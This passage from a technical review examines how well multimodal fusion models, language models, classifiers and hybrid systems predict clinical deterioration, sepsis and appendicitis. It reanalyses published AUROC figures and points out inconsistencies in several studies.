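Here [h_e; h_c] is the two vectors joined end to end, W and b are trained weights, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. If g is 0.2, the combined vector h is 80% the records vector and 20% the X-ray vector.

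### Complementary and redundant signals

A second signal helps only if it adds something that the model lacks. *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) makes this precise by splitting the information that two inputs, X₁ and X₂, provide about an outcome Y into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

- I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the inputs reduces uncertainty about the outcome.
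- R is redundant information, which either input provides alone.
- U₁ and U₂ are unique information, which only X₁ or only X₂ provides.
- S is synergy, which appears only when a model considers both inputs together.

X₁ alone provides R + U₁, so adding X₂ gains U₂ + S. The ECG and the PPG both give the pulse rate, which is redundant. Only the ECG shows how electrical activity spreads through the heart, and only the PPG shows the pulse of blood arriving at the finger. *BioSync* (2026) includes an artificial example of pure synergy, in which the correct answer depends on whether two hidden quantities, one from the heart and one from the brain, have the same sign, so neither quantity is useful alone.

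Adding a signal that measures the same thing as an existing one can still reduce noise. Averaging two equally noisy, independent readings cuts the typical error by about 29%.

Whether a signal is redundant also depends on what else is in the records. *Design Choices for Multimodal Transformer Learning with Missing and Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (2026) reports that hiding the tumour stage made every model worse at predicting survival in lung and kidney cancer, but increased the advantage of models that also had scans and gene activity data. A scan that adds almost nothing in a hospital with complete records can therefore be valuable in one without them.

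### What counts as a fair comparison

To show that adding signals helps, a fused model should beat the best single-modality model on the same patients, with similar effort spent on training both. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) shows why the single-modality model must be strong. Adding chest X-rays to records raised the AUROC from 0.760 to 0.819 with one training method, but only from 0.825 to 0.835 with a better one. The better records-only model slightly outperformed the weaker model with X-rays.

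Comparing models on the same patients is hard because doctors order tests for patients they are worried about. In the hospital database that *MoE-Health* used, only 37.4% of admissions had every modality. If a fused model is scored on those admissions and a records model is scored on all admissions, the two scores come from different groups of patients.

Lu and Nemati tested their model on live patients in two intensive care units in San Diego. It predicted who would need a breathing tube and ventilator within 24 hours. Adding X-rays to an existing model that used patient records raised the AUROC from 0.752 to 0.860. But training also readjusted the part of the model that processes records, so the X-rays may not account for the whole gain.

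The study describes 247 patient encounters, 14 of which ended in ventilation. However, the models' published sensitivity, specificity and PPV are consistent with about 189 predictions and 23 events. By those counts, the records model caught 17 events and raised 105 false alerts, while the fused model caught 9 and raised 28. Lu and Nemati had set both thresholds to catch about 60% of events in earlier patients, but neither threshold did so in this study. The fused model ranked patients better than the records model but missed more events at its chosen threshold.

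### Adding a ten-second ECG in intensive care

López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration*. Their dataset, MDS-ICU, contains 63,001 samples from 27,062 patients. Each sample pairs a 10-second, 12-lead ECG with 801 values that summarise the patient's stay up to that moment. The team trained networks to predict 33 outcomes: death over nine periods, 13 kinds of treatment, five acute events and six kinds of organ failure. Their fused network joins the ECG vector and the patient-record vector end to end, which is intermediate fusion, although they call it late fusion.

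Adding the ECG raised the mean AUROC from 0.8583 to 0.8650, so the fused network would rank about seven more of every 1,000 pairs of patients correctly. The main text reports statistically significant gains on 14 outcomes, while the appendix marks 21. Calibration changed little. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, improved from 0.084 to 0.078 for death in hospital and barely changed for the three other outcomes the team highlights.

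The largest published gains are in predicting severe low oxygen, where the score rose from 0.665 to 0.759, and cardiac arrest, where it rose from 0.810 to 0.918. The cardiac arrest result is based on only about ten test samples with the event, because the full dataset had 204 and the team kept one-twentieth of the data for testing. The 95% confidence interval with the ECG, 0.828 to 1.000, lies entirely within the interval without it, 0.743 to 1.000. The cardiac arrest label is also imprecise because it marks patients who received an electric shock to the heart, which doctors also give for rhythm disturbances without an arrest. An ECG that already shows such a disturbance makes the shock easier to predict.

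Both gains have another problem. The appendix lists scores for two records-only models, a neural network and XGBoost. For 23 of the 33 outcomes, including severe low oxygen and cardiac arrest, the two models' scores are identical to four decimal places. Two such different methods would not agree so exactly. The XGBoost column averages 0.8460, as reported, but the neural network column averages 0.850 instead of the reported 0.8583. The repeated scores are therefore probably XGBoost's, and the neural network probably did better than the appendix shows.

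If the reported averages are correct, the ECG added a total of about 0.22 across the 33 outcomes (33 × 0.0067). The nine mortality outcomes, which have separate scores for each model, account for 0.18 of this, so the other 24 gained only about 0.0015 each on average. The gains of 0.09 for severe low oxygen and 0.11 for cardiac arrest are probably overstated, because they would require the ECG to have made the remaining predictions slightly worse. The mortality gains are more reliable.

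### Emergency departments

Two of the same researchers had already tried this approach in an emergency department. In *Enhancing clinical decision support with physiological waveforms*, Lopez Alcaraz, Bouma and Strodthoff (2024) built the MDS-ED dataset from 121,195 visits to a Boston hospital. They used 470 values from the records and one 10-second ECG, all from the first 90 minutes of each visit, to predict 15 deterioration outcomes and 1,428 diagnoses. Adding the ECG to the records raised the mean AUROC from 0.837 to 0.912 for deterioration and from 0.747 to 0.826 for diagnoses.

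These gains are about ten times those in MDS-ICU, but the study compared a records-only XGBoost model with a fused neural network, so both the data and the type of model changed. When the study kept XGBoost and added eight ECG measurements to the records, such as the timing of the QRS complex, the deterioration score rose from 0.837 to 0.866. The further rise to 0.912 with the fused network reflects both the raw waveform and the change of model, and the study cannot separate their effects. MDS-ICU did include a records-only neural network, and its fused network scored 0.019 higher than XGBoost and 0.007 higher than the records-only network.

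For severe low oxygen, the combined model was again compared with a weak baseline. In MDS-ED, the records-only model scored 0.483, worse than guessing, even though its inputs included oxygen saturation. It probably learned little because only 555 of the 129,057 samples were positive. The ECG-only model scored 0.703 and the combined model 0.698, so adding records to the ECG did not help. The paper also reports inconsistent scores for the ECG-only model across all deterioration outcomes. The main results give 0.857, but the scores for the 15 individual outcomes average 0.78. The lower figure is more plausible because the paper states that records outperformed the ECG at predicting deterioration.

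In *SignalMC-MED*, a second emergency benchmark, Gustafsson, Gu and colleagues (2026) test whether combining two signals improves predictions. The benchmark covers 22,256 visits to Stanford's emergency department, each with 10 minutes of simultaneous single-lead ECG and PPG. The team turned each signal into a vector using foundation models, networks that other teams had trained on millions of recordings. For each of 20 tasks, they trained a simple linear model on the average of the two vectors.

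The combination usually did better than either signal. In validation tests of the strongest foundation model, the AUROC for predicting whether a patient would stay in hospital was 0.744 with the ECG, 0.726 with the PPG and 0.750 with both. For conditions that directly alter the heart's electrical activity, the PPG was redundant:

| Task | ECG | PPG | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm | 0.861 | 0.814 | 0.857 |
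| History of heart failure | 0.840 | 0.773 | 0.839 |
| Implanted cardiac device | 0.854 | 0.735 | 0.852 |
| History of diabetes | 0.696 | 0.702 | 0.720 |

On the nine tasks about past diagnoses, standard ECG measurements alone averaged 0.748, while the strongest foundation model using both ECG and PPG signals averaged 0.735. Adding PPG measurements to the ECG measurements lowered the score to 0.736. These averages include runs with only a tenth of the training data, which may favour simple methods such as standard measurements. Using the full 10-minute recording instead of a shorter extract improved results more reliably than using a larger model.

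Gustafsson and colleagues did not include a model that used routine records, so their benchmark cannot show what either signal adds to those records. One of the larger gains from combining the signals was in estimating the patient's age, which hospitals already record.

### The same question in three care settings

*Actionwave* (Peng, Hobley and colleagues, 2026) compared waveforms, records and their combination on matched patients in intensive care, surgery and an emergency department. The table shows the average AUROC in each setting, with the best fusion method tested.

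| Setting | Outcomes | Waveforms alone | Records alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 8 | 0.606 | 0.632 | 0.622 |
| Surgery | 7 | 0.634 | 0.690 | 0.712 |
| Emergency department | 4 | 0.567 | 0.607 | 0.609 |

In intensive care, all nine fusion methods beat waveforms alone, but none beat records alone. Fusion would have looked successful if it had been compared only with waveforms. In surgery, fusion beat both records alone and waveforms alone, and the choice among the three leading methods hardly mattered because their scores were within 0.003 of one another. In the emergency department, fusion beat records alone by only 0.003.

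The surgical result is weaker under a stricter test. In a separate analysis of the same surgical tasks, a weighted form of late fusion beat records alone by 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.012 to 0.031). But a hospital could use whichever single modality predicts each outcome better, such as waveforms for low blood pressure and records for problems with gas exchange. Compared with that approach, fusion gained only 0.005 (−0.005 to 0.012), which is compatible with no benefit.

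All these scores are low, partly because Peng and colleagues limited each network to about 500,000 trainable weights and, in intensive care, to five minutes of waveform. A stronger waveform model might change the ranking. When they combined a different architecture with pretraining on unlabelled waveforms, the average score on six of the intensive care tasks rose by 0.033, more than the 0.026 gap between waveforms and records across all eight tasks. However, they tested the improved model only on waveforms.

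### Which outcomes benefit

Waveforms help most with sudden changes in circulation. For circulatory deterioration in intensive care, Peng and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.688 with waveforms, 0.662 with records and 0.690 with both. Waveforms also beat records at predicting low blood pressure during surgery, plausibly because the shape of the arterial pressure wave can change before the pressure itself falls. Every fusion method raised the AUROC further, but the benefit of fusion over waveforms alone is less certain. For low blood pressure, weighted late fusion had a smaller area under the precision-recall curve than waveforms alone (0.151 versus 0.161), a measure that gives more weight to whether alerts are correct.

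The advantage also shrinks as models predict further ahead. In surgery, the average AUROC of a waveform-only model fell from 0.659 for predictions five minutes ahead to 0.558 for predictions 75 minutes ahead. Waveforms may therefore be more useful for an alarm in an operating theatre than for a ward score that predicts a day ahead.

Records do better when a blood test defines the outcome. Doctors diagnose kidney injury largely from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and the records already contain earlier creatinine results. In *Actionwave*, records alone beat every fusion method for predicting kidney injury, sepsis and when a patient could come off a ventilator. In MDS-ICU, adding the ECG did not improve prediction of kidney or liver failure. Records also predicted problems with gas exchange during surgery better than fusion did (0.730 versus 0.697).

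Records contain clinicians' judgement as well as measurements. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders particular tests, and the order itself is a clue. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier study that used administrative data and clinicians' actions to predict death with an AUROC of 0.89. A model that relies on such clues may do well on average but add little for patients whom nobody is worried about yet.

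The evidence conflicts on whether adding signals improves predictions of death. In *Actionwave*, records alone scored 0.590 in intensive care, while the best fusion method scored only 0.557. In MDS-ICU, adding the ECG raised the score for death within 28 days from 0.835 to 0.861, but made almost no difference for death within two days (0.881 and 0.883). If the ECG were mainly detecting an imminent collapse, the gain should be larger for death within two days than for death within 28.

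A more likely explanation is that a 12-lead ECG reveals long-standing heart disease. The records that López Alcaraz and colleagues used for MDS-ICU included neither current medication nor past diagnoses. Gustafsson and colleagues found that even a single-lead ECG can identify many patients with a history of heart failure or atrial fibrillation. The ECG may therefore be supplying information that a doctor would find in the notes. If so, a model that already had the patient's history would gain less from the ECG.

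## Do language models predict better than warning scores and classifiers?

If an ECG mainly supplies history that a doctor has already written down, a language model might get that information directly from the notes. Its training text also covers conditions too rare for a classifier to learn from one hospital's records. Researchers have mostly tested these advantages by comparing language models with trained classifiers rather than with NEWS2, so the evidence about warning scores is indirect.

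### Prompted models against trained classifiers

Wang, You and colleagues (2025), in *REACT-LLM*, compared 15 language models with six standard classifiers on intensive care records from a Boston hospital. Each record covered the patient's first 24 hours. It held 115 vital signs and blood results, each reduced to its median, along with drug doses, diagnoses, procedures and basic details. The classifiers received a table. For the language models, the team turned the table into a short narrative and asked for a prediction. These are the best AUROCs in each group for five of the seven outcomes, from patients treated between 2001 and 2012:

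| Outcome | Patients with the outcome | Best classifier | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 27% | 0.909 | 0.870 |
| Sepsis in intensive care | 47% | 0.823 | 0.689 |
| Hospital stay over 14 days | 29% | 0.855 | 0.712 |
| Intensive care within 12 hours of admission | 70% | 0.734 | 0.646 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 14% | 0.733 | 0.523 |

No language model had a higher AUROC than the best classifier on any outcome. The comparison slightly favors the language models, because the table shows the best of 15 results for them and the best of six for the classifiers. The best of a larger set is more likely to be high by chance.

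However, the classifiers were trained on 6,600 patients, about 1,800 of whom died, from the same hospital as the test patients. The language models received only a prompt with no examples (zero-shot prediction). The comparison therefore shows what a hospital with thousands of labelled records should use, but it is less informative for a hospital with none.

Thirteen of the 15 language models scored below 0.5 on predicting readmission, which is worse than guessing. A likely reason is that they ranked the sickest patients as the most likely to return, but patients who die in hospital cannot be readmitted, and 27% of this group died. A classifier learns this pattern from the labels.

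In this test, the language models received no clinical notes, which removed their main advantage. The narrative format also worked poorly for some of them. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, scored up to 0.064 higher with a structured data format than with a plain comma-separated one. The classifiers ran on default settings, so tuning would probably have widened their lead. Both the language models and the classifiers received diagnosis codes, which hospitals normally assign after discharge, so all the scores may be higher than a live system would achieve.

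Better prompts helped a little. When the team added worked examples to the prompt, the readmission AUROC of one Gemini model rose by 0.077. Neither examples nor instructions to reason step by step, take a role or check the answer made any language model predict better than the classifiers. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) tested adding similar past patients to the prompt and found that the models predicted death less often but no better.

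### Newer models, still without training

The language models in that comparison date from 2024 and 2025. A more recent test gave a different result for one outcome. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, took a version of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion weights, that other developers had trained to answer structured questions, and adapted it on hospital notes. Their system outputs the probability that the next token would be the letter for "yes", rather than writing an answer, which takes about two seconds per patient on a laptop. They compared it with XGBoost, which they trained on up to 1,000 labelled patients, and measured how many labelled patients a classifier needed to match it.

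| Outcome | MedJev, no training on the task | XGBoost | Labelled patients needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.926 | 0.902 | More than 1,000 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.671 | 0.684 | About 1,000 |
| Stay longer than 7 days | 0.688 | 0.719 | About 200 |
| Admission, predicted on arrival | 0.745 | 0.809 | About 200 |
| Admission, predicted after 2 hours | 0.742 | 0.824 | About 100 |

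The lead for death in hospital is small, and its 95% confidence interval (−0.006 to 0.054) includes zero. The classifier also had few deaths to learn from. Only 2.2% of the training admissions ended in death, so 1,000 admissions contain about 22 deaths, compared with about 5,800 in the full training set of about 265,000. A prompted model can therefore match a classifier trained on so few deaths. This is compatible with the comparison by Wang and colleagues, in which classifiers trained on about 1,800 deaths beat every prompted model.

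A second doubt is that the model was adapted on notes from the same Boston hospital as the test patients. If the notes included those patients, the model may have been trained on some of the outcomes it was tested on. This probably does not explain much of the result, since the unadapted Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.899. A two-billion-weight model from the same family scored only 0.711, so the strength of the language model matters a great deal.

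In both studies, prompted models predicted death best and did worse on admission, readmission and length of stay. Medical text describes at length the physiology that determines how ill a patient is, but whether a patient gets a bed depends on local habits, the number of free beds and who is on duty, which a language model can learn only from local data.

MedJev's probabilities were also far too high, with an average predicted risk of death of 31.2% when 2.6% of patients died. Lee and colleagues corrected this by fitting two numbers that stretch and shift the model's scores without changing the order of the patients. With 50 labelled examples, the average gap between predicted and actual risk fell from 28.6 percentage points to about 3. Predicting zero risk for every patient would give a smaller gap, 2.6 points. Their best result after correction, a gap of 0.7 points, does improve on that.

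Larger commercial models have also come close to trained ones on a different task. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) tested how well models could predict how long cancer patients would live from short descriptions of them. For several cancers, the error of GPT-5.6-Sol was within 10% of that of a random survival forest, a method trained for this purpose. For prostate cancer in one dataset, its error was lower than the forest's. Medical papers report many survival figures by type and stage of cancer, so a language model's training text covers this task unusually well, whereas there are no published figures for how many patients on a particular ward will collapse on a given night. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026, so the current gap may be narrower.

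Wang and colleagues tested 15 language models, and 14 scored above 0.80 for predicting death in hospital. In the reviews collected by Pospíšil and colleagues, the warning score NEWS reached 0.77 for predicting death at any time during the stay. But the patients differed, and the language models had blood results, drugs and diagnoses that NEWS does not use. The extra data may explain the whole difference.

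### Twenty patients and four clinicians

A classifier can predict better than a language model and still predict worse than a doctor. López Alcaraz and colleagues tested this on 20 cases from MDS-ICU, the intensive care dataset they used to measure the value of an ECG. Four clinicians with intensive care experience each received the patient's measurements and a plot of the ECG, then answered four yes-or-no questions: whether the patient would die during the stay, need drugs to raise blood pressure, need a ventilator or have failing kidneys. GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the same questions from the measurements alone, given as text.

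Each person's yes-or-no answers to a question give one sensitivity and one specificity. The team checked whether each pair was better than, level with or worse than what their own model, which combined the ECG with the records, could achieve at some threshold.

| Who answered | Better than the model | Level | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (16 comparisons) | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Language models (8 comparisons) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
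| Clinicians shown the model's probabilities | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Language models shown the model's probabilities | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Twenty cases are too few to support much of this. About 15% of the samples in the dataset come from patients who died during the stay, so the 20 cases probably include about three deaths. With three deaths, changing the answer for one of those patients moves sensitivity by 33 percentage points. Even a clinician who identified all three would have a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of 29% to 100%. The results are consistent with the model being better than both the clinicians and the language models, but they cannot show whether the clinicians did better than the language models.

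The task was also unnatural because clinicians had a list of hundreds of values and no patient to examine. Two of the four questions concerned treatment, so clinicians were partly guessing what another team had decided to do. They improved after receiving the model's probabilities, but this may be partly because they were seeing the same cases a second time. Sensitivity plus specificity rose by an average of 16 points for the language models and 12 for the clinicians. The language models gained most on the treatment questions. Passing a classifier's output to a language model is already a simple hybrid system.

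### Training the language model as well

Training on health records removes much of a language model's disadvantage. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) tested how well one language model, Mistral-7B, predicted intensive care deaths. With only a prompt it scored 0.559, barely better than guessing, and after training on health records it scored 0.887. When the researchers replaced the words in the records with meaningless codes and trained the model in the same way, it scored 0.772. The meaning of the words therefore helped considerably, presumably because the model already associated terms such as "septic shock" with danger. On the area under the precision-recall curve, the trained model scored only slightly higher than a specialist health-record model (0.424 versus 0.406).

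*Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction* includes a comparison of trained language models with a classifier that doctors at a transplant centre were already evaluating. The data came from 1,516 kidney transplant patients in Germany, and the task was to predict whether the new kidney would fail within 360 days. The classifier, which used the table of measurements, scored 0.89. Five language models trained on the measurements alone scored 0.86 to 0.88, and with the doctors' notes added they scored 0.89 or 0.90. The language models' small advantage came from the notes, since they did no better than the classifier on the measurements alone.

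Notes mattered more in ambulance records, which may contain only a few typed lines. A trained version of DeepSeek-R1 sorted patients by urgency with a macro-F1 of 0.51 using the text alone, 0.39 using vital signs and other values alone, and 0.56 using both. An older fusion network scored 0.40.

Malhotra, Devadiga and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Predictive Applications in the Intensive Care Units*, used three large language models to turn doctors' notes into vectors and trained classifiers on them to predict a high ratio of pulse to blood pressure, a sign of shock. Their best AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 for a word-vector method from 2013. But the team had first deleted all digits, punctuation and words of one or two letters, which turns "no fever" into "fever" and removes the number from "lactate 6". Because of these deletions, and because only 87 patients had the abnormal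 ratio, the study is weak evidence of what language models can do with intact notes.

In these trained systems, developers choose each outcome in advance, as they would for a classifier. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, tried to avoid this. They cut the notes from each of 702 intensive care admissions at a random time. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote questions from the notes before the cut, such as whether the patient would need dialysis, and answered them from the notes after it. This produced 6,900 questions with answers, without anyone defining the outcomes by hand.

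They used 6,400 of the questions to train gpt-oss-120b, an open model with about 120 billion weights. For each question the model produced some reasoning and a probability *p*, and received the reward

r = y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A prediction of 90% earns −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it does not. Confident mistakes therefore cost far more than cautious ones, and the best strategy is to state an honest probability.

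On 500 test questions, the model's AUROC rose from 0.699 before training to 0.799 afterwards. GPT-5, given only the prompt, scored 0.795. Before training, the model's probabilities were no more accurate than giving every question the average risk of 25%. After training, about three-quarters of the events it ranked in the most likely 10% occurred. The lead over GPT-5 is too small to show that the trained model is better, since the 500 questions come from only about 50 admissions. Turtel and colleagues work for the company that supplies the training software, and they did not compare their model with a classifier. However, they showed that one model can give usable risk estimates for many events, including some that nobody anticipated when collecting the data.

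### A classifier that consults a language model

Hybrid systems use each kind of model for part of the task. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, built one for sepsis at two emergency departments in San Diego. They started with COMPOSER, a classifier already in use at the hospitals, which estimates every hour a patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. COMPOSER uses vital signs, blood tests, drugs, existing illnesses, age and sex, and it does not score patients who look unlike its training data. With an alert threshold of 0.6, it detected most cases, but more than three in four alerts were false.

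False alerts clustered among the middling scores, so the team added a language model there and nowhere else. The combined system, COMPOSER-LLM, works as follows:

1. A score of 0.75 or more raises an alert at once. A score below 0.5 raises none.
2. For scores from 0.5 up to 0.75, a program searches the patient's notes for the passages most relevant to each of about 50 signs, such as fever, low urine output or suspicion of bacterial infection.
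3. Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, states whether each sign is present and gives a short reason. It does this three times, and the majority answer counts.
4. A calculator uses the signs to rank severe sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it, including heart failure, a blood clot in the lung and influenza.
5. The system raises an alert if sepsis is among the five most likely conditions and the language model has found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

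The calculator in the fourth step uses Bayes' rule. For a condition D and signs s₁, s₂ and so on:

P(D | signs) = P(D) × P(s₁ | D) × P(s₂ | D) × … / P(signs)

P(D) is how common the condition is, and P(s₁ | D) is how often patients with it have the first sign. As an invented example, suppose sepsis and heart failure are equally common in the department, and a patient's notes mention fever and fast breathing. If 80% of sepsis patients and 10% of heart failure patients have a fever, and 60% of both breathe fast, then sepsis gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and heart failure gets 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Sepsis is eight times as likely because of the fever. Fast breathing doesn't affect the comparison because it is equally common in both. The formula assumes that signs are independent within each condition, which they are not, so it counts two signs of the same inflammation twice. Doctors on the team chose the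 signs, and a program tuned the frequencies on one month of past patients.

The results on later patients were:

| System | Sensitivity | PPV | False alarms per patient per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alone | 72.9% | 22.6% | 0.037 |
| With the language model, scoring sepsis only | 72.1% | 31.9% | 0.021 |
| With the language model, ranking all 19 conditions | 72.1% | 52.9% | 0.0087 |

For every 100 patients with sepsis, COMPOSER alone caught 73 and raised about 250 false alerts. The full system caught 72 and raised about 64. In a unit with 20 patients like those in the study, false alerts would fall from about 18 a day to about four. The middle row shows that the search for signs of sepsis removed some of the false alerts, and the comparison with other conditions removed more.

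The live test ran from May to mid-June 2024 on real, often unfinished notes from 754 visits, 139 of them with sepsis. Adding the language model raised PPV from 25.1% to 58.2% and left sensitivity unchanged at 70.8%. The improvement seen in the retrospective data therefore held on live data, but because nurses did not see the alerts, the test cannot show whether patients benefit.

The study's design makes the published figures look better than they would on a ward. It included only patients whose COMPOSER score passed 0.5 at least once, so septic patients who never reached that score do not count as missed, and the true sensitivity is lower. An alert for a septic patient counted as correct if sepsis was anywhere in the top five conditions, but an alert for any other patient counted as false only if sepsis was ranked first. Because the system raises an alert whenever sepsis is in the top five,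 some false alerts went uncounted and the true PPV is probably lower than 52.9%. This counting rule may also explain part of the gain from ranking all 19 conditions.

The third choice was to require a suspicion of infection in the notes before the system raises an alert in the middle band. Patients counted as having sepsis only if they had blood cultures and at least four days of antibiotics, which means that a doctor had to suspect an infection. Like a model that picks up on doctors' test orders, the system may therefore often detect only that a doctor is already worried.

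Shashikumar and colleagues also asked Mixtral directly whether the patient had sepsis, without using the signs or the calculator. Sensitivity fell to 34.4%, and PPV was 35.1%. High scores still raised alerts in this version, so they can account for at most 34.4 points of sensitivity. At least half of the septic patients caught by the full system must therefore have been in the middle band, where Mixtral's direct answers found few of them. This result is weak evidence against language models in general because Mixtral dates from 2023 and the prompt asked whether sepsis was present, although the system is meant to predict it hours ahead.

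Two doctors from the team then reviewed 50 false alerts and agreed that in 31 of them (62%) there had been a suspicion of bacterial infection when the alert appeared. Such patients would probably have needed a doctor's attention anyway. The paper's summary says that 62% of the patients had bacterial infections, but the doctors did not check this. The figure is also less impressive than it looks, because the system looks for this suspicion before raising an alert in the middle band.

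### Using the language model only to fill in the form

COMPOSER-LLM still lets a language model influence whether an alert appears. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) describes a system for children with suspected appendicitis that limits the language model's role further. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, extracts about 35 items from the notes, such as temperature, white cell count and the width of the appendix on ultrasound. A fixed program deletes impossible values, such as a temperature of 45 °C. XGBoost, trained on data from 580 children in Regensburg, then calculates the risk, and the language model writes a summary for the doctor.

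They compared the system with language models that gave the diagnosis directly, at Regensburg and at a second German hospital in Düsseldorf:

| System | Regensburg: missed, of 86 | Regensburg: false alerts, of 116 | Düsseldorf: missed, of 230 | Düsseldorf: false alerts, of 71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 2 | 28 | 15 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 21 | 47 | 57 | 31 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 34 | 78 | 10 |
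| o3-pro | 7 | 43 | 67 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 26 | 76 | 13 |

The hybrid clearly performed best at Regensburg, where it missed two cases, while the same small language model working alone missed 21 and raised more false alerts. Its results in Düsseldorf were mixed. It flagged 258 of the 301 children and missed far fewer cases than GPT-5.5, but it correctly cleared only 28 of the 71 children without appendicitis, whereas GPT-5.5 cleared 61. The hybrid was right for 81% of the children, compared with the 76% that flagging every child would have achieved. Its AUROC fell from 0.982 at Regensburg to 0.804 in Düsseldorf, so XGBoost had learned patterns specific to one hospital.

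The hybrid's Düsseldorf counts also need checking. All four are identical to those of LightGBM, a different classifier that used the original table of values and no notes. This could be a coincidence, but a copying error is more likely, in which case the hybrid's real result in Düsseldorf is unknown.

Two features of the design make the test easier than diagnosis in a real emergency department. One of the inputs is the length of the hospital stay, which nobody knows at the time of diagnosis and which is likely to be longer for a child who has an operation. The notes were also artificial: Bateni and Abdolali inserted each child's values into a template, and Llama rewrote the result as natural prose. When they checked the notes, they found errors in about 3% of the values. Real notes contain abbreviations, gaps and contradictions, which would make extraction harder.

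The researchers also swapped the first and second halves of each note and had it rewritten, which left the medical content unchanged apart from any rewriting errors. At Regensburg, GPT-5.5's accuracy dropped from 75% to 62% and the hybrid's from 85% to 81%. In Düsseldorf, GPT-5.5 improved from 71% to 80%, while the hybrid fell from 81% to 76%, the same accuracy as flagging every child. The language model's direct diagnoses thus depended heavily on the order of the note, although a diagnosis should not change because a doctor describes the ultrasound before the symptoms.

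### Which work suits which model

For a common event with a clear definition and thousands of past examples, a classifier is the better choice. It always gives the same answer for the same values, and staff can move its threshold when there are too many alerts. It also needs little enough computation to run every hour on everyone, while a language model needs too much. Shin and Kim (2026) found in *GLoC-EHR* that the first 24 hours of a record average about 4,700 tokens when written out, and a whole admission 12,800. COMPOSER-LLM avoids most of this computation by using the language model only for uncertain scores, about ten times a day.

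A language model is more useful when there are few or no labels, as with rare events, new wards, and questions that come up only once. In Lee and colleagues' figures, the advantage can disappear after 100 to 200 labelled patients for outcomes such as admission, but for death it lasted beyond 1,000. A hospital could therefore start with a prompted model, correct its probabilities on local patients, and switch to a classifier as records accumulate. Language models are also the natural choice for extracting facts from notes, which is how both hybrids use them.

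It is harder to say whether language models or classifiers explain their predictions better. A classifier can list the inputs that most affected its score, but a nurse can't tell from "creatinine, age, pulse" what to do. Shin and Kim trained a language model to cite findings from the patient's record before giving its prediction. Training rewarded a finding only if a program could match it to an event in the record, and rewarded unusual findings more than routine ones. The average AUROC stayed close to that of a version that answered directly, and unsupported findings became less common. Models that were prompted but not trained for the task scored far lower.

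A citation can be accurate without being the reason for the prediction. When Shin and Kim hid the details of the events the model had cited, they detected no effect on its answers, although it still had a summary of the whole record. The explanations used for training also came from a model that had been given the outcome. Such a citation can help a clinician find the relevant blood result quickly, but it does not prove how the model reached its risk estimate.

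Unlike warning scores and classifiers, a language model can search the notes to answer a question such as "has this patient had a reaction to penicillin?" The 2026 models are good at this but not dependable. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) tested 16 models on medical reasoning over health records. The best, Opus 5, averaged 0.703 out of 1 across four types of case. GPT-5.5 scored 0.808 when the correct answer was yes and 0.562 on cases that apparently lacked the information to decide. A confident answer to a question the record cannot settle is particularly dangerous on a ward, because "no allergy recorded" and "no allergy" lead to different prescriptions.

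It therefore matters how much the language model's errors can affect alerts. In COMPOSER-LLM, if the language model misses a sign, the system may suppress the alert for a patient who scores 0.6, but not for one who scores 0.8.

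## What can video and sound add at the bedside?

The models compared so far work from what staff have already measured or written down. A camera or microphone can also capture what happens between rounds, such as a confused patient climbing out of bed. Most bedside systems analyse video and sound with purpose-built detectors, which recognise a few predefined events. Multimodal language models can describe events that were not defined in advance, relate them to the patient's record and answer a nurse's questions about them. Researchers have begun to test these abilities on movement, coughs and lung sounds. For the other signs in the table, the last column describes only possible uses.

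| What a nurse notices | What current systems mostly use | What a multimodal language model could add |
|---|---|---|
| Posture, getting out of bed | Purpose-built detectors with cameras or distance sensors | What the patient was doing and who was in the room |
| Agitation | Purpose-built movement measures; language models in research | Which drugs the patient received in the same hour |
| Pain in the face | Research classifiers that detect facial muscle movements | The time of the last painkiller |
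| Breathing effort | Programs that measure breathing rate, but not effort | A description, such as use of the neck muscles |
| Skin colour | Programs that measure the pulse from colour changes, but not pallor | A comparison with earlier days |
| Cough, wheeze | Purpose-built classifiers; language models in research | Symptoms and medical history |
| Slurred speech | Research classifiers for voice recordings | Whether the notes mention an old stroke |

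### From camera frames to an alert

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention*, studied a purpose-built detector called AI-PAM on a cancer ward in South Korea. It works in five steps:

1. A ceiling camera films a shared room, and software extracts sequences of frames.
2. A neural network locates each person's joints, which gives a simple skeleton.
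3. A program uses the positions of the joints, and how they change over time, to classify each movement as a fall or not. It tells patients apart by their beds.
4. If someone is lying or sitting on the floor, squatting or bending at the waist, the system alerts the nurses' station and enlarges the video of that room.
5. A nurse looks at the video and decides whether to go.

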